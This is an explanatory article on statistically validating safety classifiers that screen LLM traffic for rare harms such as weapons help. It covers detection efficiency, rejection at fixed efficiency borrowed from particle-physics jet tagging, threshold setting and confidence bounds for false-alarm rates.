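# Validating classifiers for rare harms when few harmful examples exist

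## What a rare-harm classifier is and how its errors are counted

A rare-harm classifier is a program that reads text passing into or out of an AI system and estimates whether it belongs to one narrow, dangerous and very uncommon category, such as practical help with making a biological weapon. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) place these classifiers around the main model. They add this second safeguard because a model trained to decline dangerous requests still answers some of them, especially when a user applies a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round the model's safeguards. Validating such a classifier means measuring, on cases with known labels, what share of the harmful text it catches and how often it flags ordinary use.

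Both measurements are simple counts, but they are difficult to make when harm is rare. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier with an error rate that would be excellent in most uses of machine learning still produces far more false alarms than correct detections, and a test set of ordinary size is too small to show whether its error rate is any lower.

### What the classifier reads and what a flag sets off

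An input classifier reads only the user's request, an output classifier reads only the model's response, and an exchange classifier reads both together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested all three kinds at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Their exchange classifier first assesses the request alone, then scores the response in batches of tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time) while the model is still writing. Reading both takes more computation, but it helps because a response can look innocent alone and harmful when read with the request.

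The classifier gives each case a numerical score and flags those that score above a threshold set by the developer. The system can then refuse, by blocking the request or cutting off the response. It can also escalate the case to a slower, more accurate classifier or queue it for review by a person.

The consequences of a false alarm differ greatly across these three settings, so a false positive rate means little unless one knows which stage it describes. Cunningham and colleagues built one system in which a small first-stage classifier read all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a second classifier roughly three times the size. Escalating that much traffic only uses computing time, whereas refusing it would make a chatbot unusable. The team could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its known attack examples. They set the second threshold so that the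 second classifier, run alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

An error rate also needs a unit, such as the exchange or the conversation. An exchange classifier that scores a response many times has many chances to flag it by mistake, and a single spurious high score could flag a long, harmless answer. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on scores averaged over neighbouring tokens. Rates per exchange also differ from rates per conversation. If a classifier raised one false alarm per 1,000 exchanges and its errors were independent, about 2% of twenty-exchange conversations would contain a false alarm.

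### The four outcomes and the rates built from them

Each test case has a true label and a decision from the classifier, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP), a false alarm |
| **Not flagged** | false negative (FN), missed harm | true negative (TN) |

With $N$ for the total of all four counts, the quantities used in validation are these:

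| Quantity | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Detection efficiency, $\varepsilon$ | TP / (TP + FN) | recall, true positive rate, sensitivity, signal efficiency |
| False positive rate, $f$ | FP / (FP + TN) | background efficiency, mis-tagging rate |
| Rejection, $R$ | $1/f$ = (FP + TN) / FP | background rejection |
| Prevalence, $\pi$ | (TP + FN) / $N$ | base rate |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | purity |
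| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / $N$ | |

Detection efficiency uses only the harmful column of the outcome table, while the false positive rate and rejection use only the harmless one. A tester can therefore measure them on a set that is half harmful, or on two separate sets, and the answers do not change with the proportions. Precision and flag rate combine the columns, so they hold only for traffic with a stated prevalence. Two identities carry the measured rates over to real traffic:

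$$\text{flag rate} = \pi\varepsilon + (1-\pi)f$$

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times \varepsilon R$$

The second shows that a flag multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by $\varepsilon R$, the detection efficiency times the rejection. The first is useful when nobody has labelled the flagged cases. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on production traffic in shadow mode (recording its decisions without acting on them) and found a flag rate of 0.05%. If every flag were a false alarm, the false positive rate on that traffic would be about 0.05% and the rejection about 2,000. If some of the flags were correct, the rejection was higher.

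The false positive rate changes with the kind of harmless case in the test set, but not with the proportion of harmless cases to harmful ones. For example, a chemistry teacher's questions and a request for a birthday poem are both harmless, but a test set made of poem requests will give a misleadingly low rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors that look for signs of an attacker taking over an LLM agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Three of its detectors flagged "hard negatives", harmless records chosen to be difficult, more often than ordinary harmless records.

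### Ten million exchanges

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 (one in 100,000) are harmful and 9,999,900 are harmless. A classifier with a detection efficiency of 90% flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and misses 10. Its false positive rate determines how many of the harmless exchanges it also flags.

| False positive rate | Rejection | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
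|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

At three minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 5,000 hours to work through the alarms in the first row and a little over 50 for those in the second. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, does not reflect this workload. The classifier in the first row is 99% accurate, which is lower than the 99.999% accuracy of a program that never flags anything.

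The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* has an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.879. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of cases, the detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision falls to 0.4%. By the second identity above, these figures imply that it flags about one harmless case in five, which can't be determined from the AUC alone.

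When one case in 100,000 is harmful, a threshold is useful only if fewer than one in several thousand harmless cases scores above it. How the classifier orders the lower-scoring 99.9% of harmless cases therefore doesn't matter, but a validation has to count the few with the highest scores.

### Rejection at fixed efficiency

Particle physicists have worked in this tail for a long time. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, two beams of protons collide 40 million times a second, and many collisions produce jets, narrow sprays of particles that each trace back to a single original particle. A jet tagger is a classifier that estimates which kind of particle started a jet. The interesting jets (the signal) come from particles such as the top quark or the Higgs boson. The ordinary ones (the background) come from light quarks and gluons, and they usually turn up orders of magnitude more often,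 as Qu, Li and Qian (2022), in *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging*, explain. They score a tagger by its rejection at a fixed detection efficiency of $X$%:

$$\mathrm{Rej}_{X\%} = 1/\mathrm{FPR} \quad \text{at} \quad \mathrm{TPR} = X\%$$

Researchers set the threshold so that the tagger keeps $X$% of the signal, then report how many background jets it processes for each one it lets through. *Performance of top-quark and W-boson tagging with ATLAS in Run 2* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2019) uses the same definition for one of the collider's two large general-purpose detectors. The rate is inverted because background efficiencies are usually small, as *CheckMATE* (2013) notes, and 1,300 is easier to read than 0.00077.

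Qu and colleagues remark that the measure is standard for jets and rare in language tasks. Physicists value it because it relates directly to discovery. A new particle shows up as an excess of events over the random fluctuation of the background, and that fluctuation grows with the square root of the background count. Doubling the rejection halves the background, which raises the significance of a given signal by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 40%. Without the better tagger, the experiment would have to run twice as long to achieve the same gain.

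AUC is a poor guide to rejection. Kasieczka, Plehn and colleagues (2019), in *The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers*, ran more than a dozen taggers on the same test set and compared their rejection at 30% efficiency. Three taggers had an AUC of 0.980 but rejections of 384, 722 and 732. The one with a rejection of 384 had the best accuracy of the three. Kumari and Sarkar (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation Z'→tt̄ Search*, found that taggers with similar AUC differed by up to a factor of three in the significance obtained for a simulated signal. Researchers still use rejection to evaluate new taggers. *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026) reports that GN3 improves on the rejection of its predecessor, ATLAS's tagger GN2, by factors of roughly 1.8, 2.3 and up to 5, depending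 on the type of background jet.

The measure transfers well to safety classifiers, but the efficiencies physicists usually choose do not. A physicist can throw away half the signal and still discover a particle in what remains. ATLAS fixed its efficiency at 50% for jets from W bosons and 80% for jets from top quarks, and Qu and colleagues mostly use 50%, going up to 99.5% only for a type of jet that stands out clearly. A safety classifier needs high efficiency, where rejection is weaker because the lower threshold that lets in more signal also lets in more background. A rejection of 1,000 at 30% efficiency is therefore no evidence that the classifier would achieve the same rejection at 90%. It would also be too weak for a very rare harm. A flag would multiply the odds that a case is harmful by 300, but if one case in 100,000 is harmful, that still leaves over 300 false alarms for each true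 one.

The efficiency label can also mislead when the test cases change. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) applies the threshold of a 70% operating point to simulated decays of a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′, where it catches 30% of the target jets.

Some papers also use a second definition of rejection. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), an article meant to standardize statistical terms for machine learning in physics, defines it as one minus the share of background selected, or $1-f$. *Application of deep learning in top pair and single top quark production* (2022) plots rejection the same way. A classifier that flags one harmless case in 10,000 has a rejection of 10,000 under the first convention and 0.9999, or 99.99%, under the second. A value below 1 or a percentage indicates the second convention, since $1/f$ cannot be smaller than 1. Usage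 can also vary within a paper. The table in Kasieczka and colleagues lists rejections in the hundreds and thousands, but their text gives the rejection as "around 1/600 to better than 1/1000", which is the false positive rate. The reciprocal is safer for rare harms, because a change from 99.9% to 99.99% looks small but removes nine in ten false alarms.

### Scarce harmful cases, doubtful harmless ones

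Unlike safety teams, physicists can get their test examples from a simulator, which labels each jet and can produce as many as computing time allows. Qu and colleagues set aside 2 million test jets for each of ten classes.

Real attempts to build a weapon are too rare to collect in large numbers. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, a team would expect to read 10 million randomly chosen exchanges to find 100 harmful ones. Most harmful test cases instead come from people paid to write them, red teaming (in which testers try to obtain harmful output from the protected system) or another language model. These cases may not resemble what real attackers send.

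Harmless examples are plentiful because almost any exchange qualifies. But a large sample of traffic also contains a few unidentified harmful exchanges, and the human or LLM labeling it can easily have a higher error rate than the one being tested.

The size of the test set also matters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Cunningham and colleagues' system, reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. At the newer system's flag rate of 0.05%, a sample of the same size would contain two or three flags, and at a rate of one in 10,000 it would most likely contain none.

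Physicists have this problem too, even with simulators. In the comparison by Kasieczka and colleagues, the best single tagger's rejection of 1,298 is based on about 150 surviving background jets out of 200,000. *The Lund Jet Plane* (2018), which compares taggers for W bosons, reports a statistical uncertainty of about 30% on its rejection at 20% signal efficiency. About eleven surviving background jets would produce an uncertainty of that size.

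A small test with no false alarms is limited evidence that a classifier's rejection is high. A classifier with a true rejection of 100,000 has a 95% chance of raising no false alarms on 5,000 harmless exchanges, but one with a true rejection of only 5,000 still has a 37% chance. On the 10 million exchanges of the earlier example, the first classifier would raise about 100 false alarms and the second about 2,000.

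## Choosing an operating point and measuring rejection there

A classifier's rejection depends on its threshold, so a validation must set the threshold before counting false alarms. If the classifier must catch a stated share of harm, the scores of the harmful examples determine the threshold, and the scores of the harmless examples then determine the rejection.

### The procedure

1. Divide the labelled cases into three parts: one for training the classifier, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test. Keep variants of the same attack in the same part, or the test will contain near-copies of the training cases.
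2. Score the harmful examples in the second part and sort them from highest to lowest.
3. Count down until you reach the required share. With $n$ harmful examples and a required efficiency of $X$, this is number $Xn$ in the list, rounded up. Put the threshold just below its score.
4. Freeze the classifier and the threshold.
5. Score the harmless test cases, count those above the threshold, and divide the total number of harmless cases by that count.
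6. Score the harmful test cases and report the share that the threshold catches.

Suppose the second part contains 50 harmful examples and the required efficiency is 80%. The threshold then goes just below the 40th-highest score. If 40 of 100,000 harmless test cases score above it, the false positive rate is 0.04% and the rejection is

$$R = \frac{100{,}000}{40} = 2{,}500.$$

For a required efficiency of 95%, the count is 47.5, so the threshold drops to the 48th score and the nominal efficiency is 96%.

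The harmless cases had no influence on the threshold, so the rejection of 2,500 is a fair measurement, subject to the statistical error on a count of 40. The tester set the threshold to catch 80% of the harmful examples, so that figure doesn't measure how well the classifier catches new ones. On average, a threshold at the 40th of 50 scores catches 40/51, or 78%, of new harmful cases from the same source, but with so few examples the true share could be well above or below that. Step 6 therefore needs harmful cases that were not used in step 3.

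Physicists have enough data for the three-way split. Besides their test jets, Qu and colleagues generated 100 million jets for training and another 500,000 per class for validation. A safety team with 50 harmful examples would have only a handful in each part. One compromise is cross-validation, in which the team divides the data into, say, five folds and scores each fold with a model trained on the other four. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for LLMs, sets the detector's threshold using such scores. Cross-validation lets the team use the same examples for training and for choosing the threshold, but the final test still requires separate ones.

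### Which rate to fix

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection efficiency against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The procedure above fixes the efficiency and reads off the false positive rate, but one can also do the reverse.

Fixing the efficiency makes sense when there is a safety requirement. If a developer has promised to catch at least 90% of requests for help with a nerve agent, the threshold must be set to achieve that, and the rejection then shows how many ordinary users will be wrongly flagged. Fixing the false positive rate makes sense when the limit is on how many refusals are tolerable or how much time reviewers have. *Gate AI* sets its limit at 1% because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass the detector when false alarms are more frequent than that. A threshold set this way is also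 more stable than one based on 50 harmful scores, because it depends only on harmless examples, which are plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues used this method to set their second-stage threshold on public chat logs. However, a fixed false positive rate doesn't guarantee any particular efficiency, so a team with a safety requirement must still check that the classifier catches enough harm.

Some common rules for choosing a threshold fix neither the efficiency nor the false positive rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports two thresholds for its classifiers, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from a public dataset of toxic text. One threshold maximizes the Youden index, which is the detection efficiency minus the false positive rate. This index gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed harm and a percentage point of false alarms. Maximizing it would favor raising the false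 positive rate from 0.1% to 5% to gain five points of efficiency, although the rejection would fall from 1,000 to 20. The other threshold is the lowest score of any harmful record, so that the classifier misses none of the 100. A single odd or mislabelled record can therefore lower the threshold for all traffic.

*Gate AI* picks the threshold with the best F1 score among those within the 1% limit. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection efficiency, so it understates the effect of false alarms if attacks are far more common in the test than in real traffic. For rare harms, maximizing detection efficiency within the limit is simpler.

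### How a better average can lose in the tail

Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, have ROC curves that cross. Classifier A scores 1% of harmless cases above every harmful case and the other 99% below. Classifier B scores 90% of harmful cases above every harmless case, but it can't recognize the other 10% and scores them like random harmless cases.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
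| AUC | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Best accuracy on a half-harmful test set | 99.5% | 95% |
| Rejection at 90% efficiency | 100 | no false alarms |
| Rejection at 99% efficiency | 100 | 1.1 |

A does better on both averages. But in traffic where one case in 100,000 is harmful, A raises about 1,000 false alarms for every true one, while B catches 90% of the harmful cases with no false alarms. If the application had to catch 99%, B would have to flag nine in ten harmless cases, and A would be the better choice, though still a bad one. The classifiers therefore have to be compared at the efficiency the application needs.

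AUC barely reflects performance at very low false positive rates because it measures the area under the whole ROC curve. The region with a false positive rate below 1% takes up one hundredth of the plot's width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the AUC. The region below one in 10,000 can add at most 0.0001, which disappears when a paper rounds to three decimals.

Real classifiers also differ in this way. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tests probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on 12 models. Among probes with an AUC above 0.96, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate still differed by up to 34 percentage points between models.

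### Reasoning's Razor

Language models usually answer questions better if they write out their reasoning first, and several developers have built safety classifiers that do this. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested whether reasoning helps when false alarms must be rare. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on about 128,000 labelled examples that included reasoning, then ran it with and without reasoning on nine sets of prompts and responses. The score was the probability the model gave to "Unsafe" rather than "Safe" as its verdict. They ran the same comparison on Lynx-8B, a model that detects hallucinations (answers that the supplied documents do not support).

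| | Safety, with reasoning | Safety, without | Hallucination, with reasoning | Hallucination, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Efficiency at 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Efficiency at 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Efficiency at 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

In the safety test, the classifier is more accurate with reasoning, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches nearly three times as much harm without it. AUC is also higher without reasoning. In the hallucination test, accuracy and AUC are both higher with reasoning, but the ROC curves cross at a false positive rate between 3% and 5%, and below that the classifier catches more hallucinations without reasoning.

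The accuracy figures use a default threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the safety classifier with reasoning flags 15.3% of harmless cases, so its accuracy figure applies to an operating point that few services could use.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. Reasoning pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Such harmless cases score as high as harmful ones, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most of the harmful ones.

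The direction of the effect seems solid, but I found less support for any particular size. Chegini and colleagues also tested eight models on the safety sets without fine-tuning them. At a 1% false positive rate, all eight caught less on average with reasoning than without, by about 2 to 24 percentage points. They write that this pattern holds across all models and datasets, but their tables show otherwise. On questions about COVID-19, one model caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the two scores for each case raised this to 79.2%, and in that model's hallucination tests, the average generally matched or beat the better method.

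Even the results in the better column are poor for a rare harm, because a rejection of 100 is far too weak. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the safety classifier caught 19.8% of harmful cases without reasoning and 3.7% with it. The benchmarks also cover broad categories such as toxic language, which are probably harder to separate from ordinary text than a narrow technical category would be. The study is therefore better evidence about how to compare classifiers than about how well a weapons classifier would perform.

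### Reporting and plotting the tail

The case for reporting detection efficiency at a low false positive rate comes largely from research on privacy. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers used to score these attacks by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of members and non-members classified correctly. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues that this is the wrong measure because it gives both kinds of error the same weight and describes only the average case. For example, an attack that identifies one person in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about everyone else has a balanced accuracy of 50.05%. An attack that does very slightly better than guessing on everybody can have the same score, even though it is useless and the first attack seriously breaches a few people's privacy.

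The paper recommends reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Privacy researchers still follow this convention. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds a partial AUC, the area under the curve at low false positive rates only, which depends less on the choice of a single operating point.

On a linear axis, every false positive rate below 1% falls in the leftmost hundredth of the plot. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold step the same width, so the stretch from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the one from 10% to 100%. With 100,000 harmless cases, the lowest nonzero rate the curve can show is 0.001%, which is a single false alarm.

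Safety classifiers need a different vertical axis. A logarithmic axis for the true positive rate suits attacks that expose members, because exposing even 1% of them is a success and the axis makes such small rates visible. A safety classifier that catches only 1% of harm has failed, and the difference that matters is between catching 90% and 99%, which a logarithmic axis makes hard to see. It is better to plot detection efficiency on a linear scale, or the share of missed harm on a logarithmic one.

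### Thresholds and prompts chosen on the test set

If a team sets a threshold so that exactly 0.1% of its harmless test cases score above it, the measured false positive rate will be 0.1% for any classifier, so the result is not evidence of the rate on new traffic. A subtler bias arises when a team tries many versions and reports the best. Suppose 20 versions of a classifier would each raise 40 false alarms on average in 100,000 harmless cases, and their counts vary independently by chance. The lowest of the 20 counts will typically be about 28, so the team would report a rejection of about 3,500 when the true value is 2,500. The real bias would usually be smaller, because versions of one classifier make many of the same mistakes. Measuring the selected version on a fresh test set removes the bias.

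When the classifier is a prompted language model, a team can also select the prompt in this way. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) gave seven models that read both text and images 15 wordings of the same safety question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings. A team that rewords the prompt therefore has to set the threshold again.

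Weng and colleagues also chose thresholds to keep the false positive rate within 5% on the training part of one benchmark, then applied them unchanged to a second benchmark. The average false positive rate on the second benchmark was above 5% for all five scoring methods they compared. Recalibrating the scores on the first benchmark did not prevent this.

*Gate AI* includes a useful check for the same problem. For each source of test data, it calculates the threshold that would have given the target false positive rate on that source alone, then reports how widely these thresholds vary. Wide variation means a single threshold is too loose for some sources and too strict for others.

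### Tied scores and yes-or-no answers

Some classifiers give scores that are too coarse to set a useful threshold at a low false-positive rate. If 300 of 10,000 harmless cases share the top score, every threshold flags either nothing or at least 3% of harmless traffic. If at most 1% of harmless traffic may be flagged, the detection efficiency is zero, even if every harmful case also has the top score.

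Chegini and colleagues asked the model QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared that number with the probability of the verdict token. When the model answered without reasoning, the token probability caught 30.6% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate, while the stated confidence caught 10.0%, and none on five of the nine safety datasets. The two scores ranked cases similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, so the loss appears to come from the stated confidence having too few distinct values near the top of its range.

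Tied scores can also make a chosen efficiency unreachable. If 30 of 50 harmful examples score 95 and another 15 score 90, the classifier can catch 60% or 90% of them but not 80%. Plotting software often draws a straight line between the two points, which suggests operating points that no threshold can produce. A system could reach them by flagging tied cases at random, but it would then treat identical requests differently. Reporting only the two real points is more honest. The tester should also state whether a score equal to the threshold counts as a flag, because when there are many ties, that choice can change the rejection by a factor of several.

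A language model that answers only yes or no has one efficiency and one false positive rate, so its ROC curve is a single point and its rejection at any other efficiency is unknown. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for local language settings, avoids this by using the probability of the model's first output token as a score. Chegini and colleagues and Weng and colleagues use a similar score that compares only the probabilities of the two permitted answers. If a model's provider does not reveal token probabilities, a tester can ask the question several times and count the yeses, but ten repetitions give only eleven possible scores.

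### What a finite test can promise about a limit

Neyman-Pearson classification limits one error rate and minimizes the other. It is named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the approach for hypothesis tests. The usual aim is to miss as little harm as possible while keeping the true false positive rate at or below a limit $\alpha$. Scott (2005) points out in *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification* that a tester can only estimate the true rate from a finite sample, and so generally cannot be certain whether a classifier meets the limit.

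Meeting the limit on the sample gives little assurance that the true rate meets it too. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and, on each one, chose the lowest threshold with a measured false positive rate of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. This happens because the rule picks a threshold whose measured rate is at or just below the limit, so the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

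Their remedy is to leave a margin. Take $n$ harmless cases that played no part in training, and let $m$ be the number that score above the threshold. The probability that the true rate exceeds $\alpha$ is then at most

$$v(m) = \sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i}\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The quantity $v(m)$ is the chance of seeing $m$ or fewer false alarms when the true rate is exactly $\alpha$. The tester picks a tolerance $\delta$, such as 5%, and uses the largest $m$ with $v(m)$ at most $\delta$. With 100,000 harmless cases, a limit of 0.1% and a tolerance of 5%, the naive rule allows 100 cases to score above the threshold, while this one allows 83. The stricter threshold lowers detection efficiency somewhat, but it keeps the true false-alarm rate within the limit in 95% of repetitions.

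If the sample of harmless cases is too small, no threshold qualifies. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if a threshold at the highest harmless score cannot guarantee the limit, no lower threshold can. A limit of 5% with a tolerance of 5% requires at least 59 harmless cases, while a limit of one in 10,000 with the same tolerance requires about 30,000.

The same method can cap missed harm if it is applied to the harmful examples instead of the harmless ones. Tong and colleagues did this with historical data on state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 records preceded a mass killing. They concluded that a forecaster who wants false alarms on at most 40% of the peaceful records should accept a limit of about 20% on missed killings, with 90% confidence. A false positive rate of 40% is a rejection of only 2.5, so a guarantee may be of little use when positives are few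 and hard to predict.

For comparing classifiers, Scott argues against disqualifying every one that appears to break the limit, since the excess may be chance and a small one may be worth having. He proposes a score, lower being better, that adds the share of missed harm to the relative excess over the limit:

$$E = \frac{\max(f-\alpha,\,0)}{\alpha} + (1-\varepsilon).$$

If the limit on the false positive rate is 0.1%, a classifier that meets it and misses 20% of harm scores 0.20. A classifier that misses 10% with a false positive rate of 0.105% scores 0.15, which is better, but at a rate of 0.12% it would score 0.30, which is worse. The weight given to exceeding the limit relative to missing harm is a convention, and a team that cares more about missed harm could reasonably choose a different one.

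Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, give a theoretical reason to finish training before choosing the threshold. They measure how much more harm a learned classifier misses than the best one available within the same limit. If the distribution of harmless cases is known and only the threshold on a fixed score remains to be chosen, this excess shrinks at least as fast as roughly one over the number of harmful examples. For richer families of classifiers, in the worst case, it shrinks only as one over the square root of that number. A hundred times as many harmful examples would then cut the excess by a factor of ten instead of a hundred.

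The guarantee from Tong and colleagues also assumes that the harmless cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the traffic the classifier will be used on. A threshold set on chat logs from one spring has no such guarantee the following autumn, when users may be asking about different things.

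## How many harmless examples a rejection claim needs

When a classifier flags $k$ of $N$ harmless test cases, the measured rejection is $R = N/k$, and the precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on $k$. For example, a rejection of 10,000 measured on 20,000 cases comes from two false alarms. One more false alarm would have lowered it to about 6,700, and one fewer would have raised it to 20,000.

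### The error on a count

Suppose a classifier flags each harmless case with the same small probability $f$, independently of the others. The number of false alarms in $N$ cases then follows a binomial distribution with mean $Nf$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Nf(1-f)}$. Because $f$ is tiny, the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{Nf}$, which a tester can estimate as $\sqrt{k}$. Dividing by the count gives the relative error:

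$$\frac{\sigma_R}{R} \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{f} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The two relative errors match because rejection is the reciprocal of the false positive rate, so a small percentage change in one produces an equal and opposite percentage change in the other. In the earlier example of 40 false alarms in 100,000 cases, the relative error is 16%, so the rejection is 2,500 give or take 400. Halving the error takes four times as many false alarms, and therefore four times as many harmless cases.

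Classifiers with higher rejection need larger test sets. If the rejection rises tenfold and the test set stays the same size, only a tenth as many false alarms remain and the relative error roughly triples. The formula also treats the threshold as fixed, so it omits the additional uncertainty about the detection efficiency when a tester sets the threshold from a few dozen harmful scores.

### No false alarms

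If no harmless case scores above the threshold, $N/k$ has no value, and the test doesn't show that the rejection is infinite. It does make high false positive rates implausible. The probability that $N$ independent cases all stay below the threshold is $(1-f)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate:

$$f_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

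The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. The corresponding lower bound on the rejection is about $N/3$, so 5,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm support a claimed rejection of about 1,700, and 30,000 support a claimed rejection of 10,000.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), replaces the 3 with 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. The approximation works well for about 30 or more cases. With ten, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

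A test of the minimum size can fail even when the classifier is much better than claimed. To support a claimed rejection of 10,000, a team could run 30,000 harmless cases, but the test passes only if there are no false alarms. If the true rejection is 20,000, the chance of passing is only 22%. Even at a true rejection of 100,000 it is 74%, so about one such test in four would fail.

A clean result is also weak evidence for choosing between two similar rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of that evidence by comparing how probable a clean result is under each rate:

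$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-f_1}{1-f_2}\right)^{N}.$$

Kaur applies this to tests that look for harmful output from a model. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 versus 1 in 2,000 is 0.77, which hardly favors either. The same formula works for false alarms. A test with no false alarms would need about 46,000 harmless cases to favor a rejection of 20,000 (one false alarm per 20,000 harmless cases) over a rejection of 10,000 by ten to one. A classifier with a rejection of 20,000 would have only a 10% chance of getting through that many cases without a false alarm.

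### The exact bound for any count

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the rule of three to any number of false alarms. It is the true rate at which $k$ or fewer false alarms would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i} f_{\text{upper}}^{\,i}\,(1-f_{\text{upper}})^{N-i} = 0.05.$$

This is the sum that Tong and colleagues use to set a threshold, solved here for the rate instead of the count.

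Nobody needs to solve the equation by hand. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) writes the limits as quantiles of beta distributions, which any statistics package can compute. For the one-sided bound, the formula is

$$f_{\text{upper}} = B(0.95;\ k+1,\ N-k),$$

where $B$ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution. When false alarms are rare, the answer is close to a constant divided by $N$. The constant is 3.0 for no false alarms, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two, 17.0 for ten, 40.7 for 30 and 118 for 100.

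Software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit for a clean test is $3.7/N$ instead of $3/N$. A claim that rejection is "at least" some value needs the one-sided bound, and the tester should state which bound the figure comes from.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is conservative. Because false alarms come in whole numbers, it generally holds in somewhat more than 95% of repetitions, so it requires more test cases. The usual textbook alternative, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsafe for small counts. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its true coverage varies erratically and that the standard advice on when to use it is unreliable. They recommend the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals for small samples. These are reasonable for describing a result, but the Clopper-Pearson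 bound is easier to defend when a safety claim depends on it.

The table gives the number of independent harmless cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is no higher than the value on the left.

| False positive rate to be shown | Rejection | With no false alarms | With 10 | With 30 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 100 | 300 | 1,700 | 4,100 | 11,800 |
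| $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 3,000 | 17,000 | 41,000 | 118,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 30,000 | 170,000 | 410,000 | 1.2 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.7 million | 4.1 million | 12 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 million | 3 million | 17 million | 41 million | 118 million |

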